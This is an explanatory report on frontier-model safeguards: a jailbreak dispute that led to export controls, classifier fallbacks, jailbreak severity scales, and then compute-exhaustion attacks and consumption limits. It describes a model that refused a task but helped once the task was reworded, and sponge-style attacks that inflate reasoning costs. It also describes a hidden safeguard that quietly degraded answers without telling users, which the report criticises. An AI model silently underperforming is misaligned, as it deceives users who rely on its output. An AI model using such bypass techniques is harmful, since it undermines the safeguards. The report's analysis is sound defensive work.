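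According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced government officials that jailbreaks exposing Fable's dangerous cybersecurity capabilities were imminent. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. The directive gave no technical reasons, so the public knows the government's case mainly through unnamed sources.

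Anthropic replied that the finding involved routine defensive work. It tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, leading companies could hardly release any new models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

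Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain the repair and test it, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, though she wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report.

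The evidence favours Anthropic on how much the finding would have helped an attacker. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same demonstration, an attacker gains little by getting it from Fable. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and Moussouris, who had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools, was the only outside expert known to have read the report. But neither disputed the basic facts, and the government has published no evidence of a more dangerous result.

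The government had a better argument about the safeguards, because Fable refused a task and then helped with much the same task when it was described differently. The check therefore depended partly on wording. The researchers used known and planted flaws, so neither their test nor weaker models' success on the easy examples shows whether the same approach would also expose flaws that only Fable can find. This uncertainty was a good reason to run more tests, but a weak reason to cut off every user within hours.

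### The return of Fable 5

The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognize the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

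The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's categories treat as benign. Anthropic did not say how many more, so the number of harmless requests blocked for each attack stopped is unknown. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique, which Anthropic said had given attackers nothing new. If so, the extra flags hindered defenders while adding very little security.

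Moussouris made this complaint in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos, while attackers could use foreign models or download models with fewer restrictions. The classifiers also affected researchers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 when the writer asked it to find recent literature on jailbreaks.

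Fable's strict safeguards made it hard to attack. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after Fable's return. An attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The test covered all of Fable's safeguards together, so it didn't measure how much the larger margin or the July classifier contributed.

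Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls. But in a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quoted, he called the episode an example of the risks of ad hoc policymaking. Companies still had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes.

### Fewer false alarms in biology

Anthropic had been even more cautious in biology, where Fable 5 at first rerouted almost all queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

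A classifier that blocks every mention of pathogens and toxins will block a great deal of medical work, because useful and dangerous projects can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. These changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The drop was largest for questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Molecular design, virology and toxicology still triggered fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

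A better classifier can improve on the trade-off in the threshold table, where the only choice is how many honest users to block for each attack caught. If it lowers the scores of medical questions but not those of dangerous ones, it blocks fewer honest users without missing more attacks. Anthropic says the August version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the company gave no miss rates. Some of the drop could therefore have come from leniency, as with Fable 5.2.

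Anthropic again chose a wide margin for cybersecurity when it released the more capable Fable 5.1 in September. It reported that the new model's classifier had fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but triggered more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic defined false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the comparison with Fable 5 may leave out some harmless requests that Anthropic chose to block.

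### Safeguards users could not see

Users knew when their requests went to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to Anthropic's description of this safeguard in the model's system card. Anthropic said that Fable would answer these requests itself instead of switching to another model, but would do so less effectively and without telling the user.

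Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse.

The harm is greater than the small percentage suggests. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request, try another model or complain about the mistake, but one who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may trust it or waste days looking for a fault in their own work. Because users cannot tell which answers the safeguard has weakened, even those it never affected have reason to doubt a poor answer.

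Anthropic soon reversed the decision. In a statement that Willison reproduced, its developer team said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cybersecurity and biology. API customers would also receive a reason for each refusal. The team said the company had wanted to release Fable quickly, and that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic also revised the system card to describe the new fallback. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

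Secrecy might still make a safeguard harder to beat. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, attackers did only slightly worse when they could not read the model's replies, but they still learned whether each attempt had failed. A hidden safeguard conceals that too, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection Anthropic gave up. Any protection from secrecy depended on misleading users about the quality of their answers, including honest users whom the classifier had flagged by mistake.

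### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about severity, which the industry had no common way to measure. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

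| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| **Breadth** | How many different tasks or targets it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
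| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the provisional level is a minimum, which the assessor can raise but not lower. For example, the assessor could raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the provider has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

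Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of Java software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could detect it, the capability gain would have been large. Today the same behavior would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the model would add no capability.

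By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. The technique's ease of use was part of what worried the government, but it doesn't affect the rating when the gain is zero. This makes sense for measuring immediate harm, though it makes the scale less useful as a warning that a safeguard is weak, since a technique tested only on easy examples could later work on harder ones.

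Measuring gain against other available tools also makes one company's score depend on its rivals' safeguards. If a competitor released an equally capable model with almost no protection, a jailbreak of Fable would add little to what attackers could already do, so its severity score would fall even though the world would be more dangerous.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score that treats breadth across companies as a reason for more concern:

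Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT reflects how well the jailbreak transfers to different subjects, and FD reflects how dangerous the answers are. If RT and FD are both 1, a jailbreak that works on every model scores 10, while one that works on only one of 20 models, and so affects one of five vendors, scores about 6.6. On Anthropic's scale, the second jailbreak could be more serious if the model it works on is far more capable than the rest.

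Resilient Cyber's writer supports a common scale but warns against relying on a single number. He points to CVSS, the 0-to-10 system that security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. Its basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system, and the US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on that score. Anthropic's four axes also leave out where the model is running, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in the furniture shop's assistant.

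He also objects to AI companies maintaining a scale for rating failures in their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest in its success, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. A company that rates a jailbreak as minor can avoid both bad publicity and an expensive repair. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Because the Forum represents AI developers, they would still be writing the standard for judging their own safeguards.

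## How can one prompt use far more computation than another?

The severity scales rate a jailbreak by what an attacker gains from the answer, but not by how much computation the answer takes to produce. Two prompts of the same length can differ in computation by a factor of a hundred or more. The amount depends on the length of the prompt and the answer, the amount of hidden reasoning, and whether the model works as an agent. An agent carries out a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and sometimes starting other agents.

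### Why writing costs more than reading

A chip has to load the model's weights from memory each time it runs the model. The model reads its prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time, so reading a 2,000-token prompt takes roughly one pass through the weights, while writing a 500-token answer takes about 500. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the chip's arithmetic units sit idle during writing while they wait for more weights.

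Providers reduce this waste by processing many requests in a batch, so that the requests share each load of the weights. But each conversation still has its own key–value cache to reread, which can take up as much memory as the model itself when the conversation is very long. Batching therefore removes only part of the extra work of writing output.

A long prompt can also require a lot of computation. In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) timed a Mistral model on prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. Part of the computing time grew in proportion to the prompt's length, and part grew with the square of the length because the model relates the tokens to one another. Doubling the prompt doubles the first part and quadruples the second. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that writing the response takes most of the time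 when the prompt is short, but reading the prompt takes longer beyond a certain length.

### The same prompt at two prices

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Request | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2,000 tokens in, 500 out** | $0.016 | $0.020 | $0.036 |
| **2,000 tokens in, 100,000 out** | $0.016 | $4.000 | $4.016 |
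| **100,000 tokens in, 500 out** | $0.800 | $0.020 | $0.820 |

The second request costs about 112 times as much as the first, though the prompts are equally long. The visible answers could be equally long too if the bill includes hidden reasoning, which could account for nearly all of the 100,000 tokens. Anthropic also sells a fast mode at twice these rates, which would raise the second request's cost to $8.03.

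These are the prices a deployer pays, and the provider's own cost may be quite different. Krupp and colleagues note that customers of commercial services see only token counts and response times, not the hardware, its power use or how the provider groups requests. The list price per token is also flat, although the computation for a long prompt grows faster than its length. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5.1, but it doesn't necessarily need a fifth less computation.

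### Reasoning, tools and agents

Deployers can often choose how much thinking a model does. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five programming tasks. A typical run cost $0.117 at the lowest thinking effort and $0.561 at the highest, nearly five times as much. The model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time across all settings, so extra thinking could do very little to raise its success rate on those four.

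Agents can multiply the cost much further. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave eight models 500 real software faults to repair. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding problem, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of these were input tokens. After each tool call, the software sends the whole history back to the model, including every earlier message and result. If each round adds c tokens, the total input over n rounds is

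c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n × (n + 1) / 2

If each round adds 2,000 new tokens, a 50-round task produces 100,000 tokens of text, but the model reads 2.55 million. In a 100-round task, it reads 10.1 million, almost four times as many.

Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text the model has already processed and stored. For Fable 5.2, rereading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. In the 50-round example, the input would cost $20.40 at full price and $1.29 with the discount on stored text, excluding any storage fee.

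The two studies differ on which tokens account for most of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that input did, even when stored text was reused. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the spending, because 96.3% of the input came from storage. Smékal warns that this split depends on the provider's prices and on how much text it can reuse. Either way, a task that takes fewer rounds usually costs less.

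An agent can also start other agents, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. If a thousand agents each incurred the $1.29 charge in the example, a single instruction would cost $1,290 before the agents had written anything.

The person giving that instruction can't easily predict what it will cost. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four attempts at the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own use poorly, consistently guessing too low.

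Using more computation did not reliably produce better work. Accuracy peaked at intermediate levels of computation, and in the runs that used a lot, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. They also used more computation on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. Bai and colleagues suspect that models cannot reliably recognize a task they can't solve and stop.

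### Overthinking and unbounded drift

A long answer is not necessarily excessive, since a hard problem may need one. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, therefore classifies excessive output by whether it still serves the task and whether the model is still on course to stop.

In overthinking, the model stays on the task and would stop by itself, but it writes more than is useful. Reasoning models, for example, sometimes produce long, repetitive reasoning when asked for 2 + 3. In unbounded drift, the output no longer reliably follows the task, or the model is no longer getting closer to finishing. It may repeat a passage over and over, or a group of agents may keep giving each other new work. Either can turn into the other, and the survey classifies such cases by what mainly keeps the output going.

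Researchers know little about why models overthink. According to the survey, overthinking is hard to isolate because it looks like ordinary reasoning carried too far. Some studies suggest that certain tokens lead a model to reason at greater length, or that irregularities in its attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, lead it into loosely related material.

Self-checking is another possible cause. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a large analysis in which models spent much of their reasoning confirming conclusions they had already reached, and rarely caught an error by doing so. Suppressing these checks cut the number of tokens by 20.3%, a worthwhile reduction but too small to explain an answer ten times too long. Extra reasoning can also lead models to abandon a correct answer.

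### Why models get stuck in loops

The causes of drift are better understood, at least for open models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition maths problems to several downloadable reasoning models. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. Loops were also more common on harder problems, with another small model looping on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest.

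That second model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, learned to reason by imitating a larger model. It looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model. A perfect imitation would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause of the looping.

They explain how with a simple model of one step in a chain of reasoning. Suppose the teacher takes an easy action, such as restating a known fact, with probability p, and otherwise takes the one step that makes progress. If the student can't tell the right step from n − 1 wrong ones, it spreads the remaining probability evenly over all n:

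probability of each possible step = (1 − p) / n

If p is 30% and n is 5, the teacher makes progress 70% of the time. The student gives each of the five steps a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Because the restatement is the most likely single option, the student at zero temperature restates the fact over and over. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the models looped at low temperature.

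A model can also loop while appearing to make progress. It makes a mistake, runs into a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake, because its errors at similar points tend to be alike. Each repeat makes the model more confident that the next words will be the same, which makes further repetition more likely. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which loops generally start at an impasse and the model then focuses on its most recent text.

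Raising the temperature breaks most loops, and developers of open reasoning models usually recommend it. But even at higher temperatures, the small models wrote much longer responses than their teacher. The added randomness seems to turn some of the drift into overthinking without correcting what the models failed to learn.

### Malice, carelessness and accident

The furniture shop could end up paying for excessive output in any of these ways.

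| Cause | Overthinking | Unbounded drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | A visitor sends questions designed to make the assistant reason at great length | A visitor sends a message designed to keep the answer from ending |
| **Careless** | The shop sets the thinking effort to maximum for questions about sofas | The shop's agent keeps retrying a broken catalogue search because nobody told it when to give up |
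| **Accidental** | A customer asks an ordinary question and the model overanalyses it | The model gets stuck on a hard delivery problem and repeats itself |

Smékal's experiment suggests how much a careless prompt can raise the cost of a task. He described each programming task in several ways, from a full specification to a short account of what the user wanted. The short account raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task, with no measurable change in how often the model succeeded. Length did not explain the difference, though. At low effort, pasting in the output of the failed tests cost least on four of the five tasks, probably because it showed exactly what had to work.

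These amounts are small compared with the fivefold difference between thinking settings. A deployer who leaves an agent at maximum effort may waste far more computation than one who writes vague instructions.

Ordinary users can use a lot of computation without anyone being careless. *BenchOverflow* (2026), a study of plain-text requests that lead to very long answers, found that even seemingly harmless use can take a notable amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues also cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose launch in January 2025 drew so many users that the service broke down. They attribute this partly to an underestimate of the computation its reasoning would need. But their source is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so the traffic is a safer explanation than the underestimate.

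### From sponge examples to inflated reasoning

The idea of attacking a model by making it use excessive computation predates ChatGPT. In *Sponge Examples* (2020, revised 2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced inputs designed to use as much time and energy as possible. They found that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation, and that an attacker can search for those that require the most. Sponge examples often increased the energy use and response time of language models by a factor of 30, but had less effect on models that process images. With a 50-character input, the team increased the response time of Microsoft's commercial translation service from one millisecond to six seconds.

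Ordinary attacks on a website's availability send more requests than the site can handle. Sponge examples make each request use more computation, so a few can have the same effect as many ordinary requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea spread to translation programs, image captioning, speech recognition and chat models. Reasoning models gave attackers more room to increase computation, because the length of their reasoning varies so widely.

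Published results also vary widely. One attack made reasoning models write six to seven times as many tokens as they did for ordinary questions, and another produced up to 46 times the normal amount of reasoning. An attack through agents' tools multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658, and the agents still completed their tasks.

Such factors depend as much on the test as on the attack. If a normal answer has 500 tokens and an attack always makes the model write up to its output limit, the factor is 10 with a limit of 5,000 tokens and 200 with a limit of 100,000. Some researchers compare the answer's length with that of the attacker's prompt instead of a normal answer. The attack that produced six to seven times the normal number of tokens has a ratio of 287 by that measure.

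A large increase in one part of a system can also become a much smaller increase overall. Gu and colleagues give a formula for a system whose stages run one after another:

overall factor = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Here A is the factor by which one stage slows down, and f is that stage's normal share of the total time. In an attack on a self-driving car's camera system, one stage ran about 454 times slower, but the whole system ran only 28 times slower. The same arithmetic applies to bills. In the Fable 5.2 example, output made up 55.6% of the normal bill and grew 200-fold, so the whole bill grew by a factor of 1 + 0.556 × 199, or about 112.

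Even a large overall increase in computation may not bring a service down. If the service has spare capacity, other users may notice nothing, and the harm is mainly financial. A smaller increase can delay everyone's requests if the service is already near its limit.

### OWASP's "unbounded consumption"

Security specialists now treat this as a standard risk. OWASP defines unbounded consumption as a weakness in an application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. By this definition, the furniture shop's application would have the weakness even if nobody had yet exploited it.

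The category covers more than excessive computation. OWASP's 2025 entry lists floods of inputs of varying length, inputs that repeatedly exceed what the model can hold, unusually demanding queries, and denial of wallet. It also includes collecting a model's answers to copy it or train a rival, and side-channel attacks, which infer a model's hidden details from how the system behaves. In these last two cases, the main loss is the provider's intellectual property. Someone copying a model might pay for every token and still cause that loss.

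Unbounded consumption rose from tenth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. For the new edition, the project tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The higher rank suggests that specialists take the risk more seriously, but because the ranking combines opinion with incident data, it doesn't show how much more often such cases occur.

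### How much of the evidence comes from commercial services

Most attack research uses open models in laboratories, and many of the methods require access to a model's weights, which commercial providers keep secret. Zhang and colleagues write that studies concentrate on a fairly small set of open models, that commercial systems remain hard to study, and that teams measure success in too many ways for easy comparison. This gap in the research is widest for unbounded drift.

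The few results from closed services vary widely. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes one attack that made the responses of OpenAI's o3 just over 2.5 times as long, and another that reportedly produced 50 to 100 times the usual number of tokens on models its developers could access only through an API. The attacks and models differed, and providers may have changed their systems since.

The evidence on ordinary use is better. Bai and colleagues measured commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hundreds of tasks, with four attempts at each, so it is well established that the computation a commercial model uses for ordinary tasks can vary greatly. The looping rates found by Pipis and colleagues come from open models, many of them small, so they are a poor guide to how often a model like Fable 5.2 gets stuck in a loop.

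## Why do input checks not stop resource abuse, and which limits do?

Input checks do little against resource abuse because they judge the text of a request, which seldom shows how much computation the answer will take or whether the person paying has agreed to it. Effective limits measure consumption in tokens, steps, time or money, and stop or slow the work at a set amount, whatever the request is about.

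### Why the text gives no warning

If a script uses the furniture shop's assistant to translate novels, a safety classifier won't flag the requests because they contain no prohibited content. A publisher could send identical requests to the same model through its own account. The only difference is that the shop has not agreed to pay for the translation.

The furniture shop can reject requests for novels as off-topic, but a visitor can also ask for an enormous amount of text about sofas. *BenchOverflow* tested nine models on nine kinds of plain request for long output. It ran 100 prompts of each kind four times and stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens. The answers were much longer than those to ordinary chat prompts and often reached the limit, although none of the prompts relied on a jailbreak.

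As with jailbreaks, a filter that looks for improbable text can't catch coherent requests in natural language, as *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) points out.

A limit on prompt length does not limit the answer, which can cost far more. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 2,000-token prompt costs 1.6 cents and a 100,000-token answer costs about $4. OWASP lists 15 measures against unbounded consumption, and its entry for input validation covers only the size of the input. Most of the measures that restrict consumption directly, such as quotas, timeouts and caps on queued actions, apply after a request has passed that check.

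### Why forecasts don't solve the problem

An input check probably can't predict a job's resource use well enough to reject the jobs that would use the most. Bai and colleagues tested whether coding agents could predict their own token use before repairing a software fault. The agents could inspect the code and run commands first, which gave them far more information than an input check has. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was still only 0.39, so the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation.

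For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting the cost of a repair was also more than twice as expensive as the repair itself. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the repair and were about as accurate as those of most other models, so forecasts can be cheap, but they are rough. Bai and colleagues suggest using them to give early warnings or to ask for a user's approval before an expensive job starts.

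Even a perfect forecast of token use would not separate abuse from honest work. All 500 repairs were legitimate tasks, yet the one that used the most tokens used about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. A provider that rejected jobs predicted to exceed some token limit would turn away the customers with the hardest problems, who may be willing to pay.

### The computation behind a refusal

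Checks also use computation, even on requests they block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers review everything a Fable model reads, including files and search results, so a long document gives them more to process.

If a classifier blocks a request partway through the answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 100,000-token prompt costs $0.80 and 5,000 tokens of output cost $0.20. When fallback is on, an Opus model then answers the same request, and Anthropic charges for that answer separately. The customer gets a credit for part of the extra cost of having a new model read the conversation.

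The rules differ when the block comes before any output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three categories in which the company still charges for the request: biology, the development of rival models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose categories in which it measures few false positives, though honest users who are blocked there also pay. In cybersecurity, where false positives are more common, an early refusal is free but still counts towards the customer's quota.

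Fallback could also waste computation by sending every later message first to the model that refused, which would refuse again. To avoid this, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over and sends the rest of the conversation straight to that model. Over-sensitive filters can do more direct harm, because if they block enough harmless requests, they deny honest users the service.

### Limits on consumption

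Each of the following limits bounds a different quantity, and each can hurt honest users if a provider or deployer sets it too low.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Who suffers if it is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output cap** | Tokens written in one answer, including hidden reasoning | The number of answers | Users with long tasks, whose answers stop midway |
| **Token quota** | Tokens used per minute | The total over a month | Other users of the same deployer's service |
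| **Spending cap** | Money spent in a month | How fast the money goes | Everyone who relies on the service, until it resumes |
| **Limit on parallel jobs** | Jobs running or waiting at once | The length of each job | Users at busy times, who have to wait |
| **Agent budget** | Steps, tokens, time or money in one task | The number of tasks | People whose hard tasks stop unfinished |
| **Loop detection** | Repetitive output | Long output that keeps changing | Users who need repetitive text |
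| **Fair scheduling** | One user's share of the hardware | The bill | People with long jobs, which run more slowly |

### Caps on one answer

The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the simplest remedy is an output cap. If the furniture shop caps answers at 1,000 tokens, the output for one answer costs at most 4 cents at Fable 5.2's price, compared with $4 for a 100,000-token answer.

Hidden reasoning makes it harder to choose the right cap. OpenAI advises newcomers to allow 25,000 tokens, which would cost up to $1 at the same price. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also warns against allowing much more than a request needs. However, *BenchOverflow* notes that strict caps can make answers worse. A deployer therefore has to choose between paying for occasional runaway reasoning and cutting off some good answers.

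### Quotas in tokens

Total output depends on both the number of answers and their length, so neither a cap on answer length nor a quota on requests is enough by itself to limit it. Suppose a script sends the shop's assistant 60 requests a minute and each answer runs to 100,000 tokens. That makes 6 million tokens a minute, which costs $240 at $40 per million. A quota of 60 requests a minute would allow all of it, but a quota of 100,000 output tokens a minute would hold the cost to $4 a minute.

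Large providers limit both requests and tokens. The lowest of the three standard sets of limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows a customer 4,000 requests but only 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable models. A customer who used every request could receive an average of at most 25 tokens per answer, so customers nearly always reach the token limit first.

Anthropic refills the allowance continuously. If C is the quota per minute and A is what remains now, the allowance after s seconds without further use is

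min(C, A + C × s / 60)

With a quota of 100,000, a customer who has just used everything has 25,000 tokens again after 15 seconds.

Providers also differ in when they count output tokens. Anthropic counts them as the model produces them, so a high output cap doesn't use up the quota. OpenAI counts the declared output cap or an estimate based on the length of the request, whichever is larger. With a quota of 150,000 tokens a minute, a deployer who allows 25,000 per answer can send only six requests a minute, even if every answer is short. OpenAI's method limits a runaway job before it starts, but deployers who set a high cap to leave room for reasoning lose part of their quota to tokens they never use.

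Neither method limits everything that customers are charged for. Anthropic's standard input quotas don't count stored text that the model rereads, although the company charges for it at a reduced rate. An agent with a long history can therefore keep adding charges while using little of its input quota.

OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic grows. Once a customer reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it takes about an hour and a half to reach 10 million. This restriction catches scripts that suddenly flood the service, but it also catches legitimate surges, such as when a shop has just appeared on television.

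These quotas apply to the deployer's whole organization or project, so one visitor can use up the shop's entire allowance. The shop then pays only $4 a minute, but its other customers get error messages. OpenAI advises deployers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for individual users, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds them. This requires a way to tell visitors apart, and a person with many accounts can still use more than the limit for one user.

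A provider needs quotas to protect itself when it sells its own flat-fee subscriptions. Anthropic's paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and others that reset weekly. Longer conversations and higher effort settings use up these limits faster, so the limits track consumption more closely than a message count would.

### Spending caps and spending alerts

A quota limits the rate of spending but not the total. At $4 a minute, the script would still cost $5,760 a day. A spending cap can stop it, but many budget settings only send a message without stopping the spending.

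| Setting | Does it stop spending? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI spend alert** | No | The customer gets a notification and requests continue |
| **OpenAI hard spend limit** | Yes | Requests fail until the next month, or until the customer raises or removes the limit |
| **Google Cloud alerts-only budget** | No | Requests continue |
| **Google Cloud spend cap** | Yes | Google pauses one service in one project, but requests already running finish |
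| **Anthropic monthly spend cap** | Yes | Requests fail until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit |

Hard caps have not always been available. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that an earlier "monthly budget" let requests continue after the budget was spent. Google introduced project caps for its Gemini models in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). A deployer who set a budget some time ago may therefore have only an alert.

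Hard caps are not exact either. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that spending can slightly exceed the limit before the block takes effect. Google's *Billing* puts the delay in its billing data for Gemini at up to about ten minutes, and says that batch jobs and agent sessions can also run past a project's cap. The customer pays for the excess, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The possible excess from a delay is

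excess = rate of spending × delay

With a ten-minute delay, the script from the quota example could run $2,400 over the cap at $240 a minute, but only $40 over at $4 a minute. A spending cap is therefore much more reliable when a token quota slows the spending first.

Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a monthly cap of $500, which spending $4 a minute would exhaust in just over two hours. On the highest standard tier, the cap is $200,000 and the quota for Fable models is 800,000 output tokens a minute, which cost $32. At that rate, output alone would take more than four days to reach the cap. Larger customers have more time to notice abuse but can lose far more money, so it makes sense for them to set a lower cap of their own.

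If an attacker runs up the furniture shop's bill until it reaches the cap, the assistant goes offline for everyone, possibly for weeks. Prepaid accounts have a similar weakness. When the credit on a prepaid Google account runs out, every key in every project linked to it stops working for Gemini at once.

Per-user limits reduce this problem. In shared business workspaces, OpenAI limits each user separately from the cap on the whole workspace, so one careless employee can run out of allowance without using up everyone else's.

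### Limits on parallel jobs and agents

A limit on parallel jobs caps the rate of output even when nobody knows how long each answer will be, because a model takes time to write. Suppose each job produces 50 tokens a second and the shop allows ten jobs at once, so an eleventh has to wait. Together, the ten jobs can produce at most 30,000 tokens a minute, which costs $1.20 at Fable 5.2's price.

Limits on queued jobs are looser. Anthropic's lowest standard limit allows 200,000 requests to wait in its batch system, which handles work that doesn't need an immediate answer. OpenAI limits the number of input tokens waiting. Neither measure includes the output those jobs will produce.

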